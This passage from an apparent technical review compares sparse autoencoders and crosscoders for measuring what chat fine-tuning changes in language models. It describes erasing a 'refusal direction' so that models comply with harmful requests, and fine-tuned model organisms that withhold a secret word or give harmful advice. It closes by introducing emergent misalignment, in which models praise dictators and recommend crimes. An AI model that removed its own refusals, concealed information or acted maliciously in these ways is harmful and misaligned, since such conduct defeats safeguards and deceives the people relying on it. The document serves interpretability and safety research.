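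A latent for bright events with few flagged pulses appeared in all four dictionaries and passed the tests in three. A latent for events dominated by flagged pulses passed only in the reference dictionary, although latents with a similar response appeared in dictionaries from other seeds. Every dictionary also had at least one latent whose average strength rose with brightness but which couldn't separate bright events from dim ones, and one dictionary had two.

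If the researchers had trained only the reference dictionary, the latent for flagged pulses would have looked as well established as the one for bright, clean events. The brightness role would also have appeared once in a list of changes made with some dictionaries and twice in a list made with another. Principal component analysis, which doesn't use an SAE, found a single direction that combined brightness with the share of flagged pulses. The model therefore probably represents this combination, but how it is split into separate latents depends on the dictionary.

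The same approach could work for fine-tuning. Researchers would define a role by its response to known inputs, find the latents in each dictionary that fill that role, and measure their combined change. This is harder for language models because properties such as deception have no equivalent of a detector reading.

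## The refusal direction and the data the dictionary was trained on

For language models, the nearest thing to a detector reading may be refusal. A chat model either declines a harmful request or goes along with it, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, identified a direction in activation space that controls which of the two happens. Like many steering vectors, it is a difference of averages, here between harmful and harmless instructions:

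r = mean(h, harmful) − mean(h, harmless)

Erasing the direction means replacing every activation h with h − (h·r̂)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, this stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones.

The refusal direction r is a good test for a dictionary because researchers found it without one and its effect on behaviour is known. If an SAE's features can't describe r compactly, it can't be because r is unimportant to the model.

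But r isn't necessarily a single feature. Arditi and colleagues leave open what it represents, which could be harmfulness rather than refusal. r also depends on the prompts used to compute it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that look harmful had one of −0.06. Steering along any of the eleven produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusals. Still, two researchers who use the same model and prompts will compute the same r.

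### Web text and chat text

In 2024, researchers used r to compare SAEs for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. They trained one SAE on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million chatbot conversations. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents, read the same middle layer and trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. Each reconstructed its own kind of text better:

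| SAE's training text | Variance explained, web text | Variance explained, chat text | Active latents, chat text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 80.8% | 75.4% | 75 |
| Chat | 74.2% | 81.2% | 57 |

On chat text, the web SAE still preserved 95.1% of the model's text-prediction performance, compared with 96.2% for the chat SAE. A researcher would have little reason to avoid the web SAE based on these scores.

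The researchers then encoded 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, ranked the latents by how much their average strength differed between the two kinds, and fitted a weighted sum of the top latents to r. A single latent from the chat SAE came closer to r than 32 latents from the web SAE did.

The chat SAE's top two latents fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and its third fired at the end of harmless ones. The web SAE's top latent often fired at the end of an assistant's answer, and its second fired on line breaks, often in texts about chemistry. A researcher reading labels for those two web SAE latents would be unlikely to think of refusal.

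To test for a causal effect, the researchers took the latent most similar to r from each SAE and erased its direction while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. Erasing the chat SAE's latent suppressed refusals more than erasing the web SAE's, and slightly more than erasing r itself.

This is likely because web text often mentions harm but rarely contains a harmful request to an assistant. An SAE trained on it gains little from dedicating a latent to such requests. The web SAE's closest latent to r seemed to represent harm in general and often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists".

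The researchers also trained both kinds of SAE on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat fine-tuning. The base-model SAE trained on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text, so the choice of training text affected this reconstruction more than the choice of model.

The experiment covered one small model and one SAE design, with a single SAE for each combination of model and text. Another seed might have given the web SAE a better refusal latent, although chat text had the advantage in two separate comparisons. Results from GPT-2 Small suggest that training text can matter more than the seed. When two dictionaries of 12,288 latents differed only in seed, about 55% of their latents had counterparts. The share was 29% when one dictionary was trained on the Pile and the other on RedPajama, another large web collection,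 and 6% when one was trained on RedPajama and the other on simple children's stories.

### How a change in refusal can disappear

Suppose fine-tuning moves the activation on harmful requests by one unit along r̂. If a chat dictionary has a latent in exactly this direction, its activation rises by 1 and probably ranks first among the changes.

Suppose a web dictionary has no such latent but has 16 perpendicular directions that each have a cosine similarity of 0.25 with r̂. Together they can express the change exactly, because 16 × 0.25² = 1. Each latent rises by only 0.25, so an unrelated latent that rises by 0.3 ranks above all of them. If the 16 latents start with an input of zero and need more than 0.3 to fire, none of them changes. The whole change is then in the reconstruction error, and the researcher will report that refusal stayed the same.

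A probe along r̂ would read 1 in every case.

The same uncertainty affects counts of refusal latents. Joad and colleagues describe refusal as a small core of latents shared by many kinds of refusal, plus a long tail of latents for particular styles and subjects. They used public SAEs, and an SAE trained on more refusals might split the core into narrower latents.

Some newer dictionaries are trained on a mixture of data. *Safety Dictionary Top-K*, a public set of SAEs with 65,536 latents each, takes half its text from the web and half from a safety dataset. Half of its activations come from the base model and half from the instruction-tuned one. This mixture should make the dictionary less likely to miss refusal. It probably also gives the dictionary more safety latents, so a larger share of any list of changes may concern safety even if the effect of fine-tuning on the model is the same.

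### SAEs usually transfer to the chat model

The researchers who compared the Qwen SAEs had previously found that an SAE trained on a base model usually works on its chat version too. They trained SAEs on web text for three pairs of models and applied each base SAE to the chat model's activations:

| Chat model | SAE trained on | Text prediction preserved | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | chat model | 99.0% | 69.2% |
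| Mistral 7B | base model | 98.9% | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | chat model | 95.8% | 76.1% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | base model | 97.6% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat model | 99.4% | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | base model | 25.3% | −1,499% |

The Gemma SAE's squared error was 16 times the variance of the activations, so it did far worse than predicting the average activation every time. The researchers attribute this to unusually large differences between the weights of the two Gemma models.

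The table also leaves out tokens with extremely large activations, which make up less than 1% of the total. Including them reduced the variance explained by the base SAE to 32.2% on Mistral and −160.2% on Qwen. Brief further training on the chat model's activations raised these figures to 65.4% and 74.2%.

The two quality measures give conflicting results even where transfer worked. On Qwen, the base SAE preserved text prediction better than the chat model's own SAE but explained 17 percentage points less variance.

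The text-prediction score compares the SAE with setting all activations to zero, which harms prediction so much that almost any working dictionary scores close to 100%. On Mistral, zeroing the activations raised the prediction loss from 1.70 to 10.37, while replacing them with the base SAE's output raised it to 1.80.

Explained variance can also hide the loss of one property. If the refusal direction accounts for 0.5% of the variance across ordinary text, a dictionary that misses it entirely loses only half a percentage point, much less than the 8-point gap on Mistral that the researchers regarded as successful transfer. Both scores average over many tokens, but refusal depends mostly on a few tokens around the start of an answer to a particular kind of request. To find out whether a dictionary can measure refusal, researchers need to check how well it reconstructs r on those tokens.

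### The feature-drift hypothesis

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) take successful transfer as evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features activate, and creates few new ones.

The SAEs in this study had 65,536 latents and were trained on web text for six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Switching from web text to chat text raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model raised it by another 2 to 3%. Changing the text had a larger effect than changing the model, as in the earlier Qwen experiment.

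Galichin and colleagues tested whether transfer worked simply because the models' activations were alike. They ran both versions of each model on the same web text and kept only the tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, roughly 13 to 17% of the total. For these tokens, they divided the number of latents active in both versions by the number active in either. This ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5, which means the versions shared about 18 to 67 of the 100 latents active in each.

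Low overlap could mean that the features changed roles or that the dictionary fits the chat model badly. Galichin and colleagues rule out a bad fit because unexplained variance rose by only 7 to 9% in total. But that figure is an average over all tokens, while the overlap is computed from the tokens that changed most, where the fit could be much worse. As with Chopra's codes, threshold crossings and swaps between similar latents could also explain some of the low overlap.

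They also divided the SAE's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations, and got a ratio between 0.3 and 0.7. A value below 1 shows that the base dictionary captured part of the change. However, an error equal to 30 to 70% of the squared change is large enough that it could include something new. Some of this error would be there without fine-tuning, and the ratio doesn't show how much.

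*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) makes a similar inference with a fixed SAE. During training, the overlap in active latents fell from 1.0 to 0.716, which the paper describes as about 28% turnover. If both sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.716 means that 83% of the original latents remained. Unexplained variance rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, and the paper concludes that a deteriorating dictionary did not cause the drift. This is reasonable, but the dictionary left more than half the variance unexplained from the start, and it would have missed a new feature in that part.

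### Refusal as a test of drift

Galichin and colleagues' main evidence is a study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They reasoned that if fine-tuning repurposed existing features, some latents in the base dictionary should fire on harmful requests in the chat model but not in the base model, and should help cause refusals.

They ranked the latents by how much more strongly they fired on harmful than on harmless requests, separately for each model. They then fitted the chat model's refusal direction with the top k latents from each ranking:

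| Number of latents (k) | Cosine with r, latents chosen on base model | Cosine with r, latents chosen on chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 of the top 64 latents were the same in both rankings. The fit of 0.51 is far better than chance, since the best fit from 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations would average about 0.17. But it leaves 74% of r's squared length unexplained (1 − 0.51² = 0.74).

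The causal test used 100 harmful requests, all of which the model answered safely before any intervention. Erasing the direction built from the chat model's 64 latents reduced the share of safe responses to about 10%, as low as erasing r itself. Erasing the direction built from the base model's latents reduced it only to about 70%. Adding the chat direction to the activations on harmless requests caused refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% for the base direction.

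This is good evidence that the chat model's 64 latents capture something that matters for refusal, but weaker evidence that the underlying features existed before fine-tuning. The target r is the difference between the chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, and the researchers chose these 64 latents by the same difference in the chat model's codes. The latents should therefore fit r better than latents chosen on another model, whether fine-tuning reused old features or created new ones.

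The prompts also differed. The chat model received requests in its chat template, but the base model received only the instruction followed by a line break, which it may not have treated as a request to an assistant. The overlap could therefore be low partly because of the difference in format.

### Whether a base dictionary could show a new concept

Suppose fine-tuning creates a new feature with the direction (1, 1)/√2, which the base model never used. The base dictionary contains only a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). When the new feature has a strength of 1, both latents rise by 0.71, and a researcher will report that fine-tuning recombined two existing features. A dictionary with 65,536 directions can describe most new features this way, at least roughly. Any part of a new feature that the dictionary can't describe would add to the reconstruction error, but a rare feature would barely change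 the average error.

A frozen base dictionary therefore has no way to list a new feature as new. It can only show old latents changing or a larger error. The feature-drift hypothesis may be right, but this instrument would produce similar results if it were wrong. (In crosscoders, some of the latents specific to the chat model concern refusal.)

Researchers could train a model to respond to an invented trigger, confirm that the trigger had no learned meaning in the base model, and repeat the analysis. If the features drifted again, drift would not be evidence against novelty. Galichin and colleagues did not include such a control.

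Experiments without a dictionary give better evidence that refusal exists before chat training, at least in some models. The Qwen SAE researchers tested three base models, which refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both the base and chat models refused only 3% of harmless requests. This contradicts Galichin and colleagues' description of refusal as absent from base models, but supports their broader hypothesis.

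In Qwen1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, erasing the chat model's refusal direction from the base model nearly eliminated the base model's refusals, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. Arditi and colleagues also found signs of the refusal direction in base models. But the SAE trained on web data for Qwen's base model represented the direction poorly, so the lack of a clear latent in an SAE doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

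The results for LLaMA 1 7B were different. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but erasing the refusal direction barely changed that rate. LLaMA's training data predates ChatGPT, whereas Qwen and Gemma may have learned to refuse partly from chatbot transcripts in their training data. Fine-tuning may therefore have added a new refusal mechanism to LLaMA, while mainly strengthening an existing one in Qwen and Gemma.

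## Features that seem to exist only in the chat model

A crosscoder has separate directions for each model, so it can identify a latent as specific to the chat model, whereas a frozen base dictionary cannot identify a feature as new. When a latent has a direction in the chat model but none in the base model, it is often wrong to conclude that chat training created the feature, partly because of the crosscoder's training loss.

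### One code and two reconstructions

For each token, the encoder reads the activations of both models, h_base and h_chat, and computes a single code, in which latent j has strength f_j. Two decoders then turn the code into two reconstructions:

ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

A latent therefore has the same strength in both models on every token, and only its directions can differ. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained the original version by minimising

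‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + μ Σ f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

The last term is the sparsity penalty, also called an L1 penalty. It adds the lengths of the two directions instead of taking the length of both joined into one long vector. If the chat direction has length 1, a base direction of length 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1, but it would raise the length of the joined vector by only 0.005. Adding the lengths therefore penalizes short directions much more, so training tends to remove them.

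Researchers then compare the lengths with a score between 0 and 1:

score = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A latent with equal lengths scores 0.5, one with no base direction scores 1, and one with no chat direction scores 0.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. They took the model-specific latents as signs of features that the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, but they called the results very preliminary and could not readily interpret most of these latents. The similar numbers are also odd, since they would mean that fine-tuning erased about as many features as it created.

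In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They called a latent chat-only if it scored at least 0.9, meaning its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. They also identified two ways the L1 penalty can produce such a latent for a feature that both models have.

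### Complete shrinkage

The first is complete shrinkage, where the penalty removes a base direction that the base model's reconstruction needs.

Suppose a feature has the same direction in both models, and that wherever it occurs it has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Let μ be 0.8. Only the product of a latent's strength and a direction's length affects the loss, so we can fix the strength at 1 and let training choose the lengths, c for chat and b for base. The loss on each of these tokens is

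(1 − c)² + (0.3 − b)² + 0.8(c + b)

This is lowest at c = 0.6 and b = 0. Keeping the correct base length of 0.3 would add 0.24 to the penalty, while setting b to 0 adds only 0.09 to the squared error. In this setting, a base direction disappears whenever the feature's strength in the base model is below μ/2.

The latent then scores 1, as if the feature were absent from the base model. The true lengths, 1 and 0.3, would have given a score of 0.85, too low to count as chat-only. The feature's contribution to the base activation is left in the reconstruction error.

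### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder does reconstruct the feature in the base model, but with other latents.

Suppose a feature has the same direction and a strength of 1 in both models, but they don't always use it on the same tokens. Out of ten tokens, it is active in both models on six, only in the chat model on two, and only in the base model on two. Because a latent has one strength for both models, a crosscoder needs at least two latents to reproduce this pattern. There are two ways to do it exactly:

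| Solution | Latents | Sparsity penalty (in units of μ) | Times a latent fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent, one chat-only, one base-only | 3 | 12 + 2 + 2 = 16 | 10 |
| One chat-only latent, one base-only | 2 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 16 |

The first solution describes the models better because its chat-only latent fires only where the chat model alone uses the feature. But both solutions have the same L1 loss, and the second needs one fewer latent, which leaves room in the dictionary for another feature. In the second solution, the chat-only latent scores 1 even though the base model has the same feature on six of the eight tokens where the latent fires.

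The same tie occurs when a feature is active on exactly the same tokens in both models. One shared latent has a penalty of 2 per token, and a chat-only latent and its matching base-only latent have a combined penalty of 2.

Minder and colleagues looked for such twins in their L1 crosscoder and found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs often fired together, as decoupling predicts. But about 60% fired mainly in different contexts, so both models can have the same direction but use it differently.

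### Latent scaling

To find out whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues ignored the base direction that the crosscoder had learned. They took the latent's chat direction d and asked how much of it would best explain the base activations. This method, latent scaling, chooses the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β f(xᵢ) d − yᵢ‖²

where the sum runs over inputs xᵢ and yᵢ is the activation to be explained. The solution is

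β = Σ f(xᵢ)(d · yᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σ f(xᵢ)²)

If d has length one, the latent's activation is always 0 or 1, and the feature has a fixed strength when present, then β is that strength multiplied by the fraction of the tokens activating the latent on which the feature is present.

Minder and colleagues computed β for each model and divided the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They used a ratio because directions overlap, so even a chat-specific direction can explain a little of the base activations by chance.

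To distinguish the two faults, they then replaced the activations with two other targets. The error ratio uses what is left of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. The reconstruction ratio uses each model's reconstruction. For the two worked examples, the results would be:

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage (base strength 0.3) | 0.3 | 0 |
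| Decoupling (six of eight tokens) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Feature absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |

Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Both examples would fail this test, though the cutoffs are a matter of judgment.

### 3,176 latents or 134

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of the two Gemma models. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time, and both were trained on the same mixture of web and chat text. One used the L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK has no penalty on lengths.

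The L1 crosscoder explained about 84% of the variance and had 3,176 chat-only latents. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88% and had 134 such latents. The number of features that chat training seemed to create therefore differed by a factor of about 24 between two dictionaries for the same models, a gap that could not be predicted from their reconstruction quality.

Latent scaling suggests that the larger number is mostly an artifact. In the L1 crosscoder, 2,132 of the 3,176 latents (67%) had a ratio above 0.6, compared with one of the 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Error ratios in the L1 crosscoder reached only about 0.5, so decoupling probably caused most of the high ratios. The 109 near-identical twins explain only a few. In most cases, the base model's version of the feature is presumably spread over several other latents.

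BatchTopK has no penalty on length, so it removes the pressure to shorten a base direction that reduces error, which is what causes shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because on every token where both models have the feature, decoupled latents take up two places in the limited budget of active latents, while a shared latent takes up one. In the table of the two solutions, BatchTopK therefore favors the one with 10 firings over the one with 16, as long as the dictionary has room for the third latent.

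The pattern held for four other pairs of models:

| Fine-tuned model | L1: latents specific to it | L1: ratio above 0.6 | BatchTopK: latents specific to it | BatchTopK: ratio above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

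The zeros in the last two rows mean that these crosscoders identified no chat-only features. This avoids false positives, but the crosscoders may also have missed what fine-tuning changed.

The number of new features found in Gemma depends on the cutoff, even with the better crosscoder and the better test, so 134 is not the true number. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 latents with both ratios below 0.2, and 979 with both below 0.4. At every cutoff, though, more latents passed in the BatchTopK crosscoder than in the other one.

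Many of the 134 chat-only latents are easy to interpret. One fires when the user says something false, another when the user asks about the model's own experiences, and several concern refusal. "How to build a bomb?" strongly activates a latent for harmful instructions but not one for prejudice, which fires on remarks about French people. When Minder and colleagues added the harmful-instructions direction to the chat model's activations on "How do I make cheese?", the model replied that it could not provide instructions, but then gave some.

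### Closing the gap between the two models' outputs

A latent can pass latent scaling and still have no effect on behaviour. Minder and colleagues therefore tested whether chat-specific latents could make base activations work like chat activations:

1. Run the base model on a conversation and record its activations at layer 13.
2. Add the chat-direction contributions of a chosen set of latents.
3. Feed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model.
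4. Measure how far the predicted next-token probabilities are from the real chat model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

With no latents added, this measures the full gap. The gap was more than three times as large over the first nine scored tokens (the very first token was not scored) as over whole responses. Adding all the latents closed 59% of the gap over all tokens and 78% over the first nine, with almost identical results for both crosscoders. The two crosscoders contain about the same amount of information about the difference between the models, even though one has 3,176 chat-only latents and the other has 134.

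To test the score itself, the researchers took the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents and the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder, and split each set in half by score. On the first nine tokens, BatchTopK's top half closed 50% of the gap and its bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. When the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half nearly matched BatchTopK's on the first nine tokens, so the L1 crosscoder had learned useful latents, but the original score did not rank them above the others.

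The decoupling example suggests why. On the six tokens where both models have the feature, adding the chat-only latent to the base activation raises the feature's strength from 1 to 2, which moves the base activation further from the chat activation.

BatchTopK's 50% result is strong evidence that its score tracks something causal, but it comes from 1,588 latents, most of which scored below the 0.9 cutoff for chat-only. The result doesn't show that the top 134 latents account for the chat model's behaviour.

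The list also leaves out much of the difference between the models. In another test, the researchers combined the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error, so that only the error carried information about chat training. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the chat reconstruction did, for both crosscoders, so the error, which no latent describes, contained at least as much of the difference as the reconstruction. On the first nine tokens, however, the error closed less than half as much of the gap as the reconstruction did. Crosscoder latents may therefore describe the start of a chat model's answer fairly well, but the rest much less well.

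The latents may partly capture the chat format. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone, with no dictionary, closed as much of the gap as the 50% of latents with the highest chat-specificity, or slightly more.

### The bias against exclusive features

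Crosscoders can also miss features that are specific to one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, attribute this to the same L1 loss. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty in both models but also reduces the error in both. Suppose a latent reduces error by 1.0 and incurs a penalty of 0.6 in each model where it is active. Its net benefit is 0.4 if it is exclusive to one model and 0.8 if it is shared. A dictionary with too few latents for all the features will therefore fill up with shared ones first.

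An exclusive latent can compete with shared latents only by explaining more. In comparisons of small Claude models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to contexts with no obvious connection to each other. This may be why Lindsey and colleagues found so many of them hard to interpret. In artificial data, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450.

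BatchTopK doesn't remove this bias. Minder and colleagues point out that it still favors a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. When they gave each model its own limit on active latents, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed latent scaling didn't increase.

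The L1 crosscoder represents some shared features with latents that look exclusive to the chat model, and it may have no separate latents for features that really are exclusive to it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address the second fault by dividing the dictionary in advance. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has one set of latents for model A, one for model B, and one for both. The latents in A's set have no direction in B, so making them shared has no benefit. They developed it to compare models with different architectures, which have no common starting point and whose activations may have different numbers of dimensions.

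Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the new design on artificial activations with 2,048 known features, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other. It recovered more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were features. It usually also produced more false positives, some of which were shared features listed as exclusive. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, because later tests can remove false positives but can't recover missed features.

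This is reasonable for screening, but it makes the design unsuitable for counting differences. The researcher sets the size of the exclusive sets, and every latent in them would get an extreme score even if the two models were identical.

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore check exclusivity without the crosscoder. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate a latent's direction, and steer each model with its own version of that direction. A language model then rates how similar the effects are. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, the dedicated latents got the highest exclusivity rating more often than the standard crosscoder's most extreme latents did. The ratings for shared latents were almost the same in both designs.

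A latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions appeared in Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism appeared in Llama. Steering with either latent strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. The Party latent appeared in every run, but the American one was missing from some, which is another example of results depending on the seed. A latent that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text unexpectedly appeared in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

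Calling the feature "exclusive" to Qwen means only that Llama has no direction corresponding to Qwen's under a linear map. Llama may well have learned what the Party's positions are.

### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

The bias against exclusive features should matter most when fine-tuning changes little, as in the two rows of zeros for medicine and reasoning. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a crosscoder for this case. It reserves 80% of its latents for differences between the models and adds a term to the loss:

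‖(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ f_j (d_j,tuned − d_j,base)‖²

The sum covers only the reserved latents, so the shared latents can't represent the change. The training text includes answers generated by each model, which are then run through both models to make the differences between the models more visible.

Kassem and colleagues tested it on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. Two treated a false fact as true, one withheld a secret word, one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, and six gave harmful advice. For each organism, they took the three reserved latents with the most extreme length scores. They counted the organism as a success if steering with one of these latents produced or suppressed the known behaviour and the texts that activated that latent made sense.

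Delta-Crosscoder found the planted behaviour in all ten cases. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, the remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had proposed, found it in six. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents found it in four, and one with 200 found it in four or five (the paper gives both numbers). Their reconstructions were about equally good, so whether a comparison finds a planted behaviour can depend on a design choice that barely affects the usual quality measures.

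The paper reports these results as false-positive rates of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40 to 60% for the others. It counts a false positive when a method fails to find any working latent for an organism, which most researchers would call a miss. A false positive would normally be a listed latent that has nothing to do with the behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder has many of these, since Kassem and colleagues say that in most settings only the top latent of the three caused the behaviour and the others had no systematic effect.

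They also ran a null test, which no earlier crosscoder study had reported, by training a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their length score is one direction's length divided by the sum of both directions' lengths, so 0.5 again means equal lengths. All the reserved latents scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a clear effect when used for steering.

This rules out one serious failure, but the test is easy to pass. When the models are identical, their activations never differ, so the extra loss term penalises any difference between the two directions. If the two sets of directions start equal, as they did in Minder and colleagues' crosscoders, they receive identical updates throughout training. Even an L1 crosscoder would then pass, although most of its chat-only latents on real models are spurious. A harder null test would use two models that differ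 in ways that don't matter, such as two copies fine-tuned on the same data in a different order.

The paper is also unclear about how the null scores compare with scores from real fine-tuning. It reports a value of "52.5" for the most extreme latent in one organism, although the scale runs from 0 to 1. If this means 52.5%, the latent is well outside the null range, but its shorter direction is still about 90% as long as its longer one, so Minder and colleagues would classify it as shared. The two models' directions for the same latent also had a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.2. The latents that Delta-Crosscoder finds may therefore mostly point in different directions in the two models, rather than exist in only one of them.

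Kassem and colleagues describe the results as robust to dictionary size. Steering still worked with a dictionary about six times as large, but around six related latents replaced the one or two dominant ones. The number of features a planted behaviour seemed to involve therefore depended on the dictionary, even though the behaviour was detectable with both.

### A new feature or an old one in a new place

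Even a latent that passes every test may represent a feature the base model already had. Suppose the base model has a feature with direction u, which is active when a character in a story declines an invitation. After chat training, the same feature is also active at the end of harmful requests. On those requests, the crosscoder must add u to the chat reconstruction and nothing to the base reconstruction, so it needs a chat-only latent. Latent scaling uses only the tokens where this latent fires. The base activations there contain no u, so both ratios are 0, just as they would be for a new feature created by chat training.

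Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that it can happen in artificial data. They generated activations for two models from a common pool of features and varied how often each feature was active in both models at once. Features that were rarely active in both at once came out as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model, although neither model had a feature the other lacked. This could also explain the similar numbers of learned and forgotten features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

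Refusal is probably a real example of a feature that looks chat-only but already exists in the base model. The BatchTopK crosscoder has several refusal latents classified as chat-only in Gemma 2 2B, but in Gemma 2 9B, chat training seems to have strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base model already had.

Comparing latents' directions can help show whether a chat-only direction u is new. If the base model already had u, another latent may have u as its base direction, as with the L1 twins that fired in different contexts. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any shared or base-only latent, which is some evidence that its chat-only directions are new. But the crosscoder could have spread the base model's version of a direction over many latents, as the web-trained SAE for Qwen did with the refusal direction, and then no single latent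 would match.

A feature can also keep its role but change direction between the base and chat models. Latent scaling checks the base activations only along the chat direction d, so if the base model represents the feature in a perpendicular direction, d · h_base is 0 and the latent is wrongly classified as chat-specific. This is a realistic possibility, because Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents whose directions in the two models had little or no similarity.

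Steering the base model doesn't settle the question either. When Kassem and colleagues added the latent for a false belief about baking to the base model's activations, the model endorsed the false claim. They treat such results as a sign that a capability was already present but inactive. The experiment shows that the base model's later layers respond to the latent's direction, but not that its earlier layers ever produce it.

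A more direct check would be to run the base model on a large, varied collection of text and look for tokens whose activations have an unusually large component along the chat-only direction. If those tokens consistently shared the same kind of content, the base model would already be using the direction. If no such pattern appeared, the feature might be new, or the collection might not contain the texts that activate it.

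## Emergent misalignment measured with SAE latents, directions and subspaces

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

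Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking the model open-ended questions many times and having another language model grade the answers for alignment and coherence. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48. Grading rules also differ, so rates from different studies aren't comparable.

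Several groups have used SAE latents, mean-difference directions and subspaces to look for the internal change behind emergent misalignment. Their results show which findings depend on the method.

### The toxic persona latent

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token. They trained it on the GPT-4o base model's middle-layer activations on pre-training text. They then applied the frozen SAE to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or on bad advice in one of eight fields, such as health, law or car maintenance.

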